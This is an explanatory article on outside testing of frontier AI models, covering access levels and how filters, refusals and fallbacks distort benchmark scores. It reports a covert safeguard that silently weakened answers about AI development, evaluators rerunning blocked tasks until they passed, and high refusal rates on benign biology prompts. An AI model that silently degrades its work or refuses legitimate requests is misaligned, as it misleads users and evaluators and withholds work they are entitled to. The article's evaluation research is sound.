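# Testing AI models through public APIs, before release, and without safeguards: what each kind of access can show

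## Which versions of a model can an outside tester be given?

A large language model is a program that answers requests with text, code or actions. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Since a model that helps a virologist may also help someone who wants to spread a virus, these companies test each new model for dangerous abilities. People outside the company also test it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, assigns these outside testers three functions: checking the developer's results, trying their own methods, and sometimes contributing knowledge the developer lacks.

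*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI, describes outside testing of AI models as a young field. Government testers include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Non-profit evaluators include METR, which measures how far a model can get through a substantial task on its own. Some companies build benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) or test models for clients; Irregular, for example, specialises in cybersecurity. Academics also test whichever models they can access.

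Most outside testers get the product on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. A few testers get more access under private contracts, so two scores for "the same model" may describe different things.

### One request through a deployed system

Customers' programs query a released model through its public endpoint, also called its public API. The deployed system is everything that produces the responses there, including the model, its refusal training, filters, routing between models, and settings such as the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation. Settings alone can change a result. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's June 2026 model, reports that the model had become worse at some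 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that Anthropic largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt of its claude.ai app. A researcher using the public endpoint supplies a different system prompt, or none, and so tests the model without that fix.

Suppose the researcher asks Claude Fable 5, the general-release form of that model, about a laboratory method. Before any answer appears, the request is checked by safeguard classifiers, which are separate filters that screen prompts or answers and can block or reroute them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says they check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a test that has the model open a file can trigger a filter because of text the tester didn't write. If a filter is triggered, the researcher receives an empty answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*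 describes this as a normal, successful response, not an error, with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

If a request gets past the filters, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's endpoint marks such a refusal with the same stop reason as a filter's block, so a tester has to check the category field to learn which classifier, if any, fired. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models so that, when a request has both good and bad uses, they can give a safe, high-level answer instead of complying fully or refusing outright. Such an answer may not show that anything was left out, and a grader who awards points for detail will just find less of it.

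The classifiers keep running while the model generates its answer, and they can stop it partway through. If that happens, Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial answer.

After a filter fires, a weaker model may answer in place of the one requested, which is called a fallback. In Anthropic's apps this happens by default and the user sees a notice. At the public endpoint the customer has to ask for it, and the response then names the model that wrote it. For about an hour after a fallback, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model instead of Fable 5. In a test with dozens of steps, the weaker model may therefore do much of the remaining work after one early block.

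Users can detect a block or a fallback, but when Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, it also had a safeguard they had no way of detecting. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted the next day, described interventions to "limit Claude's effectiveness" when someone asked for help building frontier language models. Within days Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

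A low score at a public endpoint can therefore mean that the model is unable to do the task, that the system refused it, or that another model answered. If a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks and a filter blocks half of the 100 at random, it scores about 40, the same as an unfiltered model that can solve only 40. If a fallback model then solves 30% of the blocked tasks, the score rises to about 55, which doesn't match what either model would score alone. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page in the manual for its evaluation tool Inspect, warns that a refused item typically scores zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect can record refusals and fallbacks separately, but testers have to check those records.

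### Capability, propensity and the right version to test

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, while its propensities are what it tends to do when left to itself, such as deceiving the person who set the task or sabotaging the work. Hurel and colleagues list separate assessments for each, along with safeguard testing, which checks whether the protections hold against someone trying to get round them.

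Measuring a model's capability requires elicitation, the work of getting it to show the most it can do through prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training. Any capability score is a lower bound, since a more skilled tester might have got a higher one, and refusals lower the score further. Capability testers therefore want refusals removed, while safeguard testers want them exactly as customers encounter them. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction, suggesting a version with limited safety training for work on underlying capabilities and one with representative safeguards for adversarial testing.

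A tester who gets past the public endpoint may receive any of several things.

A **pre-release checkpoint** is a saved version of a model that testers receive before launch. It may differ from the released version because training often continues after testers receive it.

A **version with filters off** is the same model without its safeguard classifiers. It can still refuse requests because its refusal training is in the weights. The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms that Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers that can decline a request to Fable 5.

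A **helpful-only model** is a version trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic found that its own helpful-only version still tended to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of biology tasks, but judged the effect on its conclusions insignificant. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a June 2026 study, was motivated partly by the concern that this kind of training may teach shallow habits that fail outside the topics it covered. Another concern was that a model trained to answer harmful prompts may become harmful more generally, even in reply to innocent questions. If so, a helpful-only model would be poorly suited to measuring propensity, even if it worked well for measuring capability.

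A **fine-tuning API** lets customers train a closed model further on their own data without receiving its weights. A tester can use it for elicitation or to train away refusals, within the limits of the developer's data screening.

**Access to internals** covers the model's weights, its activations (the values the network computes as it runs), and its gradients (how a small change in each weight would change the result). With these, a tester can look for signs of deception or hidden abilities without relying on the model's output.

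An **embedded evaluator** works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Brundage and colleagues outline how this can be done with existing legal and physical arrangements, such as company laptops, isolated rooms and confidentiality agreements. Their list of what an auditor might see includes staff interviews, approval emails and meetings, as well as the model.

A tester can be given a model before release, without safeguards, or both. People tend to confuse the two kinds of access because privileged testers often get both at once. Mythos 5 is a released model without the filters, although only vetted partners can use it. Outside testers attacked Fable 5's cybersecurity filters before launch, so they had early access with the safeguards on. Anthropic gives its external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

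In Anthropic's biology tests, the red-teamers, experts who probe a model for dangerous help, generally used a helpful-only version that was also an earlier snapshot. Anthropic did not compare it directly with the final Mythos 5 but expected the dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar, which is probably right. Still, if the finished model would produce different results, the difference could come from the missing refusals or from the later training, and the test design gives no way to tell which.

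### A vocabulary for access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far at a common vocabulary for external access. It separates model access, information about the model, and time, because a developer can give a tester plenty of one and little of another.

Outside testers can have four levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, they have no access before release and can test only the commercial product. Its guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, and its rate limits may prevent testers from collecting enough samples for a firm result. With black-box access, testers can send requests and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals or the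 ability to fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets testers examine activations, gradients and the classifiers.

Grey-box access lets a tester see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a certain one-word answer 1% of the time, a tester who draws a hundred samples has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. A tester with log-probabilities can see the 1% immediately. Log-probabilities help in the same way with longer answers, though these are harder to assess.

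This scheme classes helpful-only models as black-box access because it sorts access by how far a tester can see into the model. A tester with a helpful-only version still sees only what goes in and what comes out, as does a tester with a checkpoint or with the classifiers turned off. "Black-box" therefore covers both a tester who has a third of their questions blocked by a filter and one who gets no refusals. That difference could easily affect a capability score more than the difference between black-box and grey-box access.

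A developer can disclose information about the training data, the configuration of the deployed system, its own evaluations and its safety measures. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure is a bare assertion, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Comprehensive disclosure means full reports and transcripts.

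Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and end up finding the obvious problems. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a week. A long testing period also has a drawback, because the model can change so much before launch that the testers' version no longer represents it.

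From these three dimensions the paper builds three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, a switch for the classifiers | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform, assertions about internal results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds grey-box: fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Adds run-time settings and a detailed account of the developer's evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
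| AL3 | Adds white-box: activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves | Adds contents of the datasets, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

The paper ties these levels to grades of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. AL1 is meant as the minimum, but a one-week test falls short of it regardless of which version the testers had. At the other end of the scale, as of January 2026 the authors knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

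More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another, or for less time. For example, log-probabilities let a hurried tester reach a firm result from fewer samples. But a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, remains very hard to find by sending requests, even for a tester who has read the whole training dataset.

Papers also use the access labels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 but place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place both at AL1. Brundage and colleagues class chain-of-thought outputs as grey-box. However, they list "production" and "low-mitigation" variants of a model as separate kinds of access, and include the low-mitigation kind because it avoids "refusal contamination" of capability results. To interpret a score, readers need to know which variant was tested at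 least as much as they need to know the access level.

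## What does a score from a public endpoint measure?

When filters and fallbacks stand between a tester and a model, a benchmark score is an average over two groups of test items. The requested model answered some of them itself, and on the rest a refusal or another model's answer replaced its own. The share of replaced items is the intervention rate, q. Suppose the requested model gets a fraction a of its own items right, and the fallback model gets a fraction f of the replaced items right. Then

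score = (1 − q) × a + q × f

This is the blended score. A tester who leaves fallback off, or marks every fallback answer as wrong, sets f to zero. This gives the strict score, (1 − q) × a, which is the share of the whole test that the requested model answered correctly.

A capability tester instead wants to know what the weights would score if nothing stopped the model from answering. That score is (1 − q) × a + q × h, where h is the accuracy the model would have had on the items it didn't answer. Nobody can observe h from outside, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the weights' score lies between the strict score and the strict score plus q. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because it shrinks the sampling error but leaves the two bounds q apart.

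### A worked case: GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Claude Fable 5 on it in June 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the public endpoint refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company switched on fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker Anthropic model. The blended score was 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives the strict score as 55.56%. The blended score corresponds to second place on Vals AI's leaderboard, and the strict score to 94th.

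The gap between the two scores, 37.62 points, equals q × f. Since f can't exceed 1, q must be at least 37.62%, or about 75 of the 198 questions. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly by itself, so at most 44.44% (88 questions) can have gone elsewhere. Adding q to the strict score gives an upper bound of between 93.18% and 100% for the weights' own score. On this evidence alone, the weights' score could be anything from 55.56% to at least 93.18%.

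The bottom of that range is hard to believe, because Fable 5 would have to get every replaced question wrong, while blind guessing among four options gets a quarter of them right. It is more useful to assume that Fable 5 would have done at least as well on those questions as Opus 4.8 did. Then h is at least f, and the blended score becomes the lower bound, so the range shrinks to between 93.18% and 100%. This assumption has not been measured, but it seems fairly safe for science questions.

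Anthropic can run the same weights without the filters, and its own run of Claude Mythos 5 averaged 94.1% over five trials. The blended score was about one point away from that, and the strict score was nearly 39 points away. The blended score was so close because Opus 4.8 is also very good at these questions. The figures imply that it correctly answered at least 85% of the ones it took over from Mythos 5. Anthropic regards the test as saturated and plans to stop reporting it. On a harder test, where the two models are further apart, the blended score would be a worse guide to what the weights can do.

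The formula also assumes that swapping in the fallback model's answers changes nothing else. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, came close to testing this directly. Their benchmark shows a model some input-output examples from a hidden program and asks for the output on a new input. They ran the same prompts on Fable 5 alone, on Fable 5 with fallback, and on Opus 4.8. Merging the two single-model runs closely predicted the score with fallback (0.91 against 0.92). The prompts and answers were short, and the formula should work best in such cases.

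### The June 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5

Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by an index of ten benchmarks, tested Fable 5 before launch with fallback switched on. It published a blended score of 64.9, the highest on the index, and recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with fallbacks on 9% of the questions.

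If a tester publishes a blended score and q but no strict score, readers can still calculate a range for the weights' own score. That score differs from the blended score by q × (h − f), which is at most q in either direction. For Humanity's Last Exam, the range is 44% to 62%, or 53% to 62% if Fable 5 is at least as good as its fallback on the replaced questions. Anthropic's unfiltered run scored 59.0%. Some of the gap between that and the blended score of 53% probably comes from the set-up rather than the filters, because Opus 4.8 also scored higher when Anthropic tested it (49.8%) than when Artificial Analysis did (under 46%).

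Fallback also shrinks a model's measured lead over the model it falls back to. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. But Opus 4.8 answered for both models on the 9% of questions that fell back, so the whole lead must come from the other 91%, where it was closer to 8 points. In general, the measured lead is (1 − q) times the lead on questions that didn't fall back, where q is the share that did.

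ProgramBench is that extreme case. It gives a model a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to rebuild the source code, which Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block. The system refused all 200 tasks. According to 机器之心's *交白卷也排第一？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, the benchmark's leaderboard still ranked Fable 5 first based on its results elsewhere, and readers protested that a blank exam paper should get zero. Zero is a fair score for the public service, but as a claim about the weights it has no more support than first place does, since with q at 1 the bounds run from 0% to 100%. Anthropic's internal results suggest that the first-place ranking was right, though no outside tester could have established that through the public endpoint. On the 166 tasks that the company kept, the unfiltered weights passed 84–93% of the hidden tests, against 79–88% for Opus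 4.8.

An average over many benchmarks can hide the effect of refusals. Vals AI's overall index mostly covers work that the filters don't block, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. Refusals hardly matter for most of Vals AI's tests, but on GPQA Diamond the same change in scoring lowered the score by 37.62 points.

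ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, published no verified score because it did not want its private questions to be subject to Anthropic's data-retention rules.

### The intervention rate belongs to the run

The value of q can vary even for one model and one subject, because it depends on whether the text of a task resembles what the classifiers are meant to detect. Testers can't easily predict that from the subject. Endor Labs, a software-security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing security vulnerabilities and found no refusals. Most people would call ProgramBench less sensitive, but all 200 of its tasks hit a block.

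Even the same test can produce different fallback rates. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic saw fallbacks in 20.9% of its Fable 5 trials, while *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 27.6% of 801 trials. The two teams used different harnesses, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Davidovich and colleagues also ran each task under three levels of security restriction, which may have led the model to use commands that look more suspicious. Whatever caused the difference, a tester can't assume that q from someone else's run applies to their own.

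The best published practice is to report q along with both scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), on the updated model that Anthropic released in September, comes close. It gives the number of fallback-assisted tasks for two benchmarks, so readers can work out the rest. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 23 of 267 task runs involved a fallback, and 16 of those succeeded. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 involved a fallback, and 32 of those succeeded, while Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone.

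| Test and tester | Intervention rate | Blended score | Strict score | Range for the weights' own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 (Vals AI) | 37.6–44.4% | 93.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% to at least 93.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis) | 9% | 53% | not given | 44% to 62% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 20.9% | 84.3% | not given | 63.4% to 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 (Vals AI) | 8.6% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
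| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 (Vals AI) | 74.4% | 22.9% | 10.7% | 10.7% to 85.1% |
| ProgramBench, Fable 5 | 100% | not given | 0% | 0% to 100% |

The ranges come from the formula and don't include sampling error. The SRE Bench row is nearly useless as a measure of capability. Assuming that Fable 5.1 is at least as good as its fallbacks made the GPQA Diamond score useful, but even with that assumption, its weights could score anywhere from 22.9% to 85.1% on SRE Bench.

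Accuracy on only the tasks the classifiers left untouched is a score on a different, smaller test. For SRE Bench, that score would be 28 of 67, or 42%, and it could be compared only with other models' scores on the same 67 tasks. The classifiers picked out the other 195 tasks by content rather than at random, and tasks that look like hacking may well be harder or easier than the rest.

### When a filter fires halfway through

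Agents' Last Exam, a UC Berkeley-led benchmark of long professional tasks from 55 industries, made that kind of comparison. Its evaluators separated the tasks Fable 5 worked on alone from those on which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks involving Opus 4.8 and 22.0% overall, compared with 24.0% overall for GPT-5.5.

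The same article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which is inconsistent with the scores. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the composite would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% requires a diverted share of about 15%, or between 13% and 17% after allowing for rounding in the published figures.

The most likely explanation comes from a note on the exam's leaderboard, which 机器之心 translated into Chinese. When a run hit an outright access restriction, the evaluators repeated it until the task went through. The 35% may therefore be the share of tasks on which the system refused at least once. The composite would then be based on the completed runs, fewer of which contained a fallback. This is a guess, because the evaluators may also have weighted tasks unequally. Either way, 35% is not a suitable value for q in the formula.

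Repeating a run until it isn't blocked also affects the score. A model given the same task twice may take different steps, and only some of those steps trigger a filter. By keeping the runs that weren't blocked, the evaluators selected those in which Fable 5 happened to work in a way that didn't look suspicious, and these may not be the runs in which it worked best.

The division between touched and untouched items is less clear in long tasks. LatchBio, a biology data company, found that on several of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started analysing the data. In the median such case, the model had produced about 1,900 tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and run four commands before the block. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file in a format biologists use for single-cell data. The classifiers apparently reacted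 to the data rather than the question.

For such a task, f measures the joint accuracy of a model that starts the work and a weaker one that finishes it, not the accuracy of the fallback model alone. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench results give a rough idea of how much this lowers the score. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, and Fable 5, with 20.9% of its trials handed over to Opus 4.8 partway, scored 84.3%. If the two did equally well wherever no filter fired, the whole 3.7-point difference comes from the handed-over trials, which would have scored about 18 points lower. Yet Opus 4.8 working alone trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points over the full test. The stronger model's advantage may be greatest on the flagged tasks, or taking over a half-finished task may be harder than starting a new one. Chance could also explain part of the 18 points, because dividing the overall difference by 0.209 multiplies its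 noise nearly fivefold.

Testers also have to notice the handover. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded it in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs afterwards to find out which model had done the work. Testing through another company's software can make the model even harder to identify. Endor Labs (2026) repeated its vulnerability test through Cursor, a code editor that offers several developers' models. It saw no handover to Opus 4.8, but had not checked whether one would have been visible. It also found that Cursor was serving a mixture of Fable 5 variants, with and without extended reasoning. Endor Labs thought the results were too strong to have come from Opus 4.8. That inference is reasonable, but it uses the score to identify the model, whereas a test is supposed to start with a known model and measure its score.

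### Interventions that testers cannot see

All of these calculations require the tester to count the replaced items. Testers could not do this for Fable 5 at launch, because its hidden safeguard weakened answers about frontier AI development without notice. 机器之心 mentions altered prompts and steering vectors among the techniques. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that the developer adds to the network's activations to push its behaviour in some direction.

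A hidden intervention adds a term to the mixture. If it affects a share r of the items, and the weakened model gets a fraction d of them right, then

score = (1 − q − r) × a + q × f + r × d

The tester can read q from the logs but not r. The upper bound on the weights' own score rises by r, so without knowing r, the tester can no longer give an upper bound below 100%. The transcripts don't help either. Anthropic's system card mentions that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic fixed this before launch, but a tester who saw such failures in a transcript would naturally have attributed them to the model's limits.

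Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how AI is evaluated, objected that outside testers could no longer tell whether a model had failed a task or the developer had blocked it. Other critics cared more about fairness and trust. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of their responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging everyone else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy lent credibility to the claim that AI safety is a cover for monopoly.

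Anthropic had separate reasons for having the safeguard and for hiding it. According to the system card, the company added the restriction because it worries about speeding up other developers who build equally dangerous systems, possibly without equivalent protections. Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but if nobody enforced that rule, the developers most willing to break it would benefit most.

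On 11 June, Willison (2026) reproduced a statement giving Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. Anthropic thought an invisible one could be narrower, ready sooner, and less likely to catch innocent requests. But the company made the safeguard visible within days of launch.

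The original argument has some merit, because someone who doesn't know that a filter exists won't try to get round it. Anthropic also warned when it changed course that users might see more false positives. But the change is still good for testers, because a false positive that shows up in the log raises q and widens the range without making the range incorrect.

Anthropic had also estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a safeguard's share of traffic is a poor guide to how much of a benchmark it affects. The visible filters intervened in under 5% of sessions, but on at least 37.6% of GPQA Diamond and all of ProgramBench. Similarly, a test of AI engineering could consist almost entirely of the kinds of requests that make up that 0.03%. Such tests matter to anyone who wants to know how close models are to doing AI research by themselves.

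The doubt also affected tests outside AI engineering. The leaderboard note for Agents' Last Exam warned that Anthropic might be silently serving a weaker version of Fable 5, that retries could not correct for this, and that the score might therefore be too low. Anthropic had described a narrow policy, but the evaluators could not confirm how narrow it was, so they applied the warning to the whole result. Their June scores are now well out of date. On version 1.1 of the exam, the best agent that Snorkel AI lists passes 45.9% of the tasks.

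### What users receive

A score from a public endpoint includes the effects of the safeguards, which is useful to someone deciding whether to buy the service. Davidovich and colleagues left Fable 5's default fallback on to test what organisations actually deploy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* similarly argues that a score without the classifiers describes a version of the model the public can't use, and that what a developer can count on in practice may matter more than its peak performance.

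People who use Anthropic's apps get the performance measured by the blended score. Customers whose programs call the public endpoint get the performance measured by the strict score, unless they have switched on fallback. LatchBio recommends fallback for biological work so that a late refusal doesn't waste the whole task. Where filters rarely fire, the two scores are nearly the same, and the public score is also a good estimate of capability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Anthropic measured 95% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, both scored 85.0%.

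A public score measures the service well only for users whose requests resemble the test, and only until the developer adjusts its filters. A law firm could mostly rely on Fable 5's first place on Vals AI's legal benchmark. A biology laboratory in June 2026 could expect about 93.18% with fallback switched on and about 55.56% without it. Neither setting gave customers the 94.1% that the weights could reach.

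## How far do refusals differ between developers on the same biology and cyber tasks?

In biology and cybersecurity, intervention rates are high and differ greatly between developers' systems. If the rates were the same, refusals would lower all scores in a similar way and do little harm to comparisons. Testers also look for dangerous capabilities in these fields. Developers build filters to catch requests that could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and a test of whether a model could give such help has to contain requests that look the same.

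*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks from molecular biology. In the most sensitive one, the agent had to get DNA fragments past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time, so they have no capability score on that task. The older Claude Sonnet 4 never refused, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. In another task, programming a laboratory robot, only GPT-5.4 refused any attempts.

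### Identical prompts, 19 models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured differences in refusals with 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats one protein-design task, changing only the target protein. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models through public endpoints, with the same short system prompt. Other language models judged whether each response was a refusal.

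The strict refusal rate, which counts both open refusals and evasive answers, ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 90.9%, three other Claude models about 75% each, and GPT-5.5 65.8%. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.8%.

Much of this difference comes from refusals of harmless requests. On the benign prompts alone, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and Grok 4.20 refused 3.0%. Suppose both models could solve 70% of a test made of such tasks, and each refused easy and hard tasks at the same rate. Their strict scores, which count refusals as failures, would be about 16% for Claude and 68% for Grok. A reader who took these scores as measures of capability would wrongly conclude that Grok was about four times as capable as Claude.

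Refusal counts miss the information a model withholds when it answers only in part. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and the intervention rate doesn't include those answers.

A model with a high refusal rate may still have poorly targeted safeguards. Weidener and colleagues measure targeting with Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. Grok 4.20 scores highest, at 0.79, while Kimi K2.6 scores 0.04 because it refuses nearly everything. The score depends heavily on which dangerous prompts are used. The live leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, calculates J with 15 openly harmful requests in place of the dual-use prompts, which raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.13 to 0.92.

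### An odds ratio of 21

Weidener and colleagues fitted a regression to 12,684 responses from 18 of the models to isolate the effect of the developer. After adjusting for task type and risk level, they found that the odds of refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest.

The four Claude models refused about 79% of prompts, a little over four times the rate of the other fourteen models, which refused about 18%. The odds ratio of 21 is much larger because it compares odds, which are the number of refusals divided by the number of other responses. The two percentages give an odds ratio of about 17, and the adjustment raises it to 21.

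The paper gives two 95% confidence intervals for the same estimate. Clustering the responses by prompt gives 14.58 to 30.34, and clustering them by model gives 5.70 to 77.55, which Weidener and colleagues call the honest interval. Clustering by prompt allows for the fact that some prompts provoke refusals from every model, but it treats a model's answers to different prompts as independent. They aren't, because a model behind a strict filter will refuse repeatedly. Each model supplied about 700 responses, but a model's responses all come from one developer, so the data contain only 18 separate cases for comparing developers, four of them Anthropic's, and another thousand prompts would barely help.

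Even that interval may be too narrow. Its calculation assumes the four Claude models are independent, but they probably share some of their filters, and three of them had overall refusal rates within half a point of one another. The regression is good evidence that Anthropic's service refused far more of these prompts in May 2026 than most others did, but much weaker evidence of how Anthropic's next model will behave.

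Weidener and colleagues attribute the effect to the access path, meaning everything between the customer and the weights, rather than to the weights themselves. One of their reasons is that 99.8% of the Claude refusals carried the label "safety policy", but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their software automatically gave that label to any response marked as filtered. A second experiment is more persuasive. They reran 36 of the prompts on five models with different system prompts, one of which included an instruction to refuse whenever in doubt. Under that instruction, the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from almost zero to 86.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on the benign prompts stayed at 41.7%. A filter outside the model that is largely unaffected by the system prompt would produce Claude's result.

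### Where the refusals come from

*RefusalBench* consists of single questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents that work through data files, and recorded whether each refusal came from the provider's filter or the model itself. Its 61 "routine" tasks come from published research. One is to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. The 46 "red-team" tasks conceal a hazard. For example, a user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, which can be identified as a toxin only from the attached sequence file.

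The team tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times per combination. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks, which were legitimate work, and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks.

Provider filters caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model refused another 4% after reasoning about them. The model didn't receive the blocked tasks and might have refused some of them, so turning the filter off wouldn't necessarily bring the rate down to 4%. The split is less certain for Claude models, because Anthropic's endpoint gives the stop reason "refusal" for both filter blocks and the model's own refusals, and Wintermute and colleagues counted them all as filter blocks.

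Refusal rates on the routine and red-team tasks were closely correlated across the 16 combinations (0.91), which the paper takes as a sign that the wording of a request triggers the refusal. Differences in developers' overall strictness would produce the same correlation. The tasks themselves better support the wording explanation, because the routine ones are full of words like "pathogen" and the red-team ones avoid them. A low refusal rate on the red-team tasks may also mean that the model failed to recognise the toxin, in which case the rate reflects a lack of skill rather than a permissive policy.

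LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's biology refusals came from the model itself rather than from filters. Privileged access with the filters switched off would therefore remove many of GPT-5.5's refusals but hardly any of Grok 4.6's.

### A different set of prompts gives a different ranking

The broadest comparison is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts written by fifteen specialists, putting each prompt to each model ten times. *BioTIER* classifies 398 of the prompts as ones that models should refuse when the general public asks, and the other 144 as harmless ones that they should answer. Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the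 lowest share of any model.

Developers have begun to publish their own refusal scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a correct refusal rate of 64.6% for the Beam model, second among 13 models. In the 52-model comparison, eight Claude models scored above 90%.

Several models appear in both *RefusalBench* and *BioTIER*, and the two don't agree well.

| Model | RefusalBench, benign prompts refused | RefusalBench, all prompts refused | BioTIER, high-risk prompts refused |
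|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 94.6% | under 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
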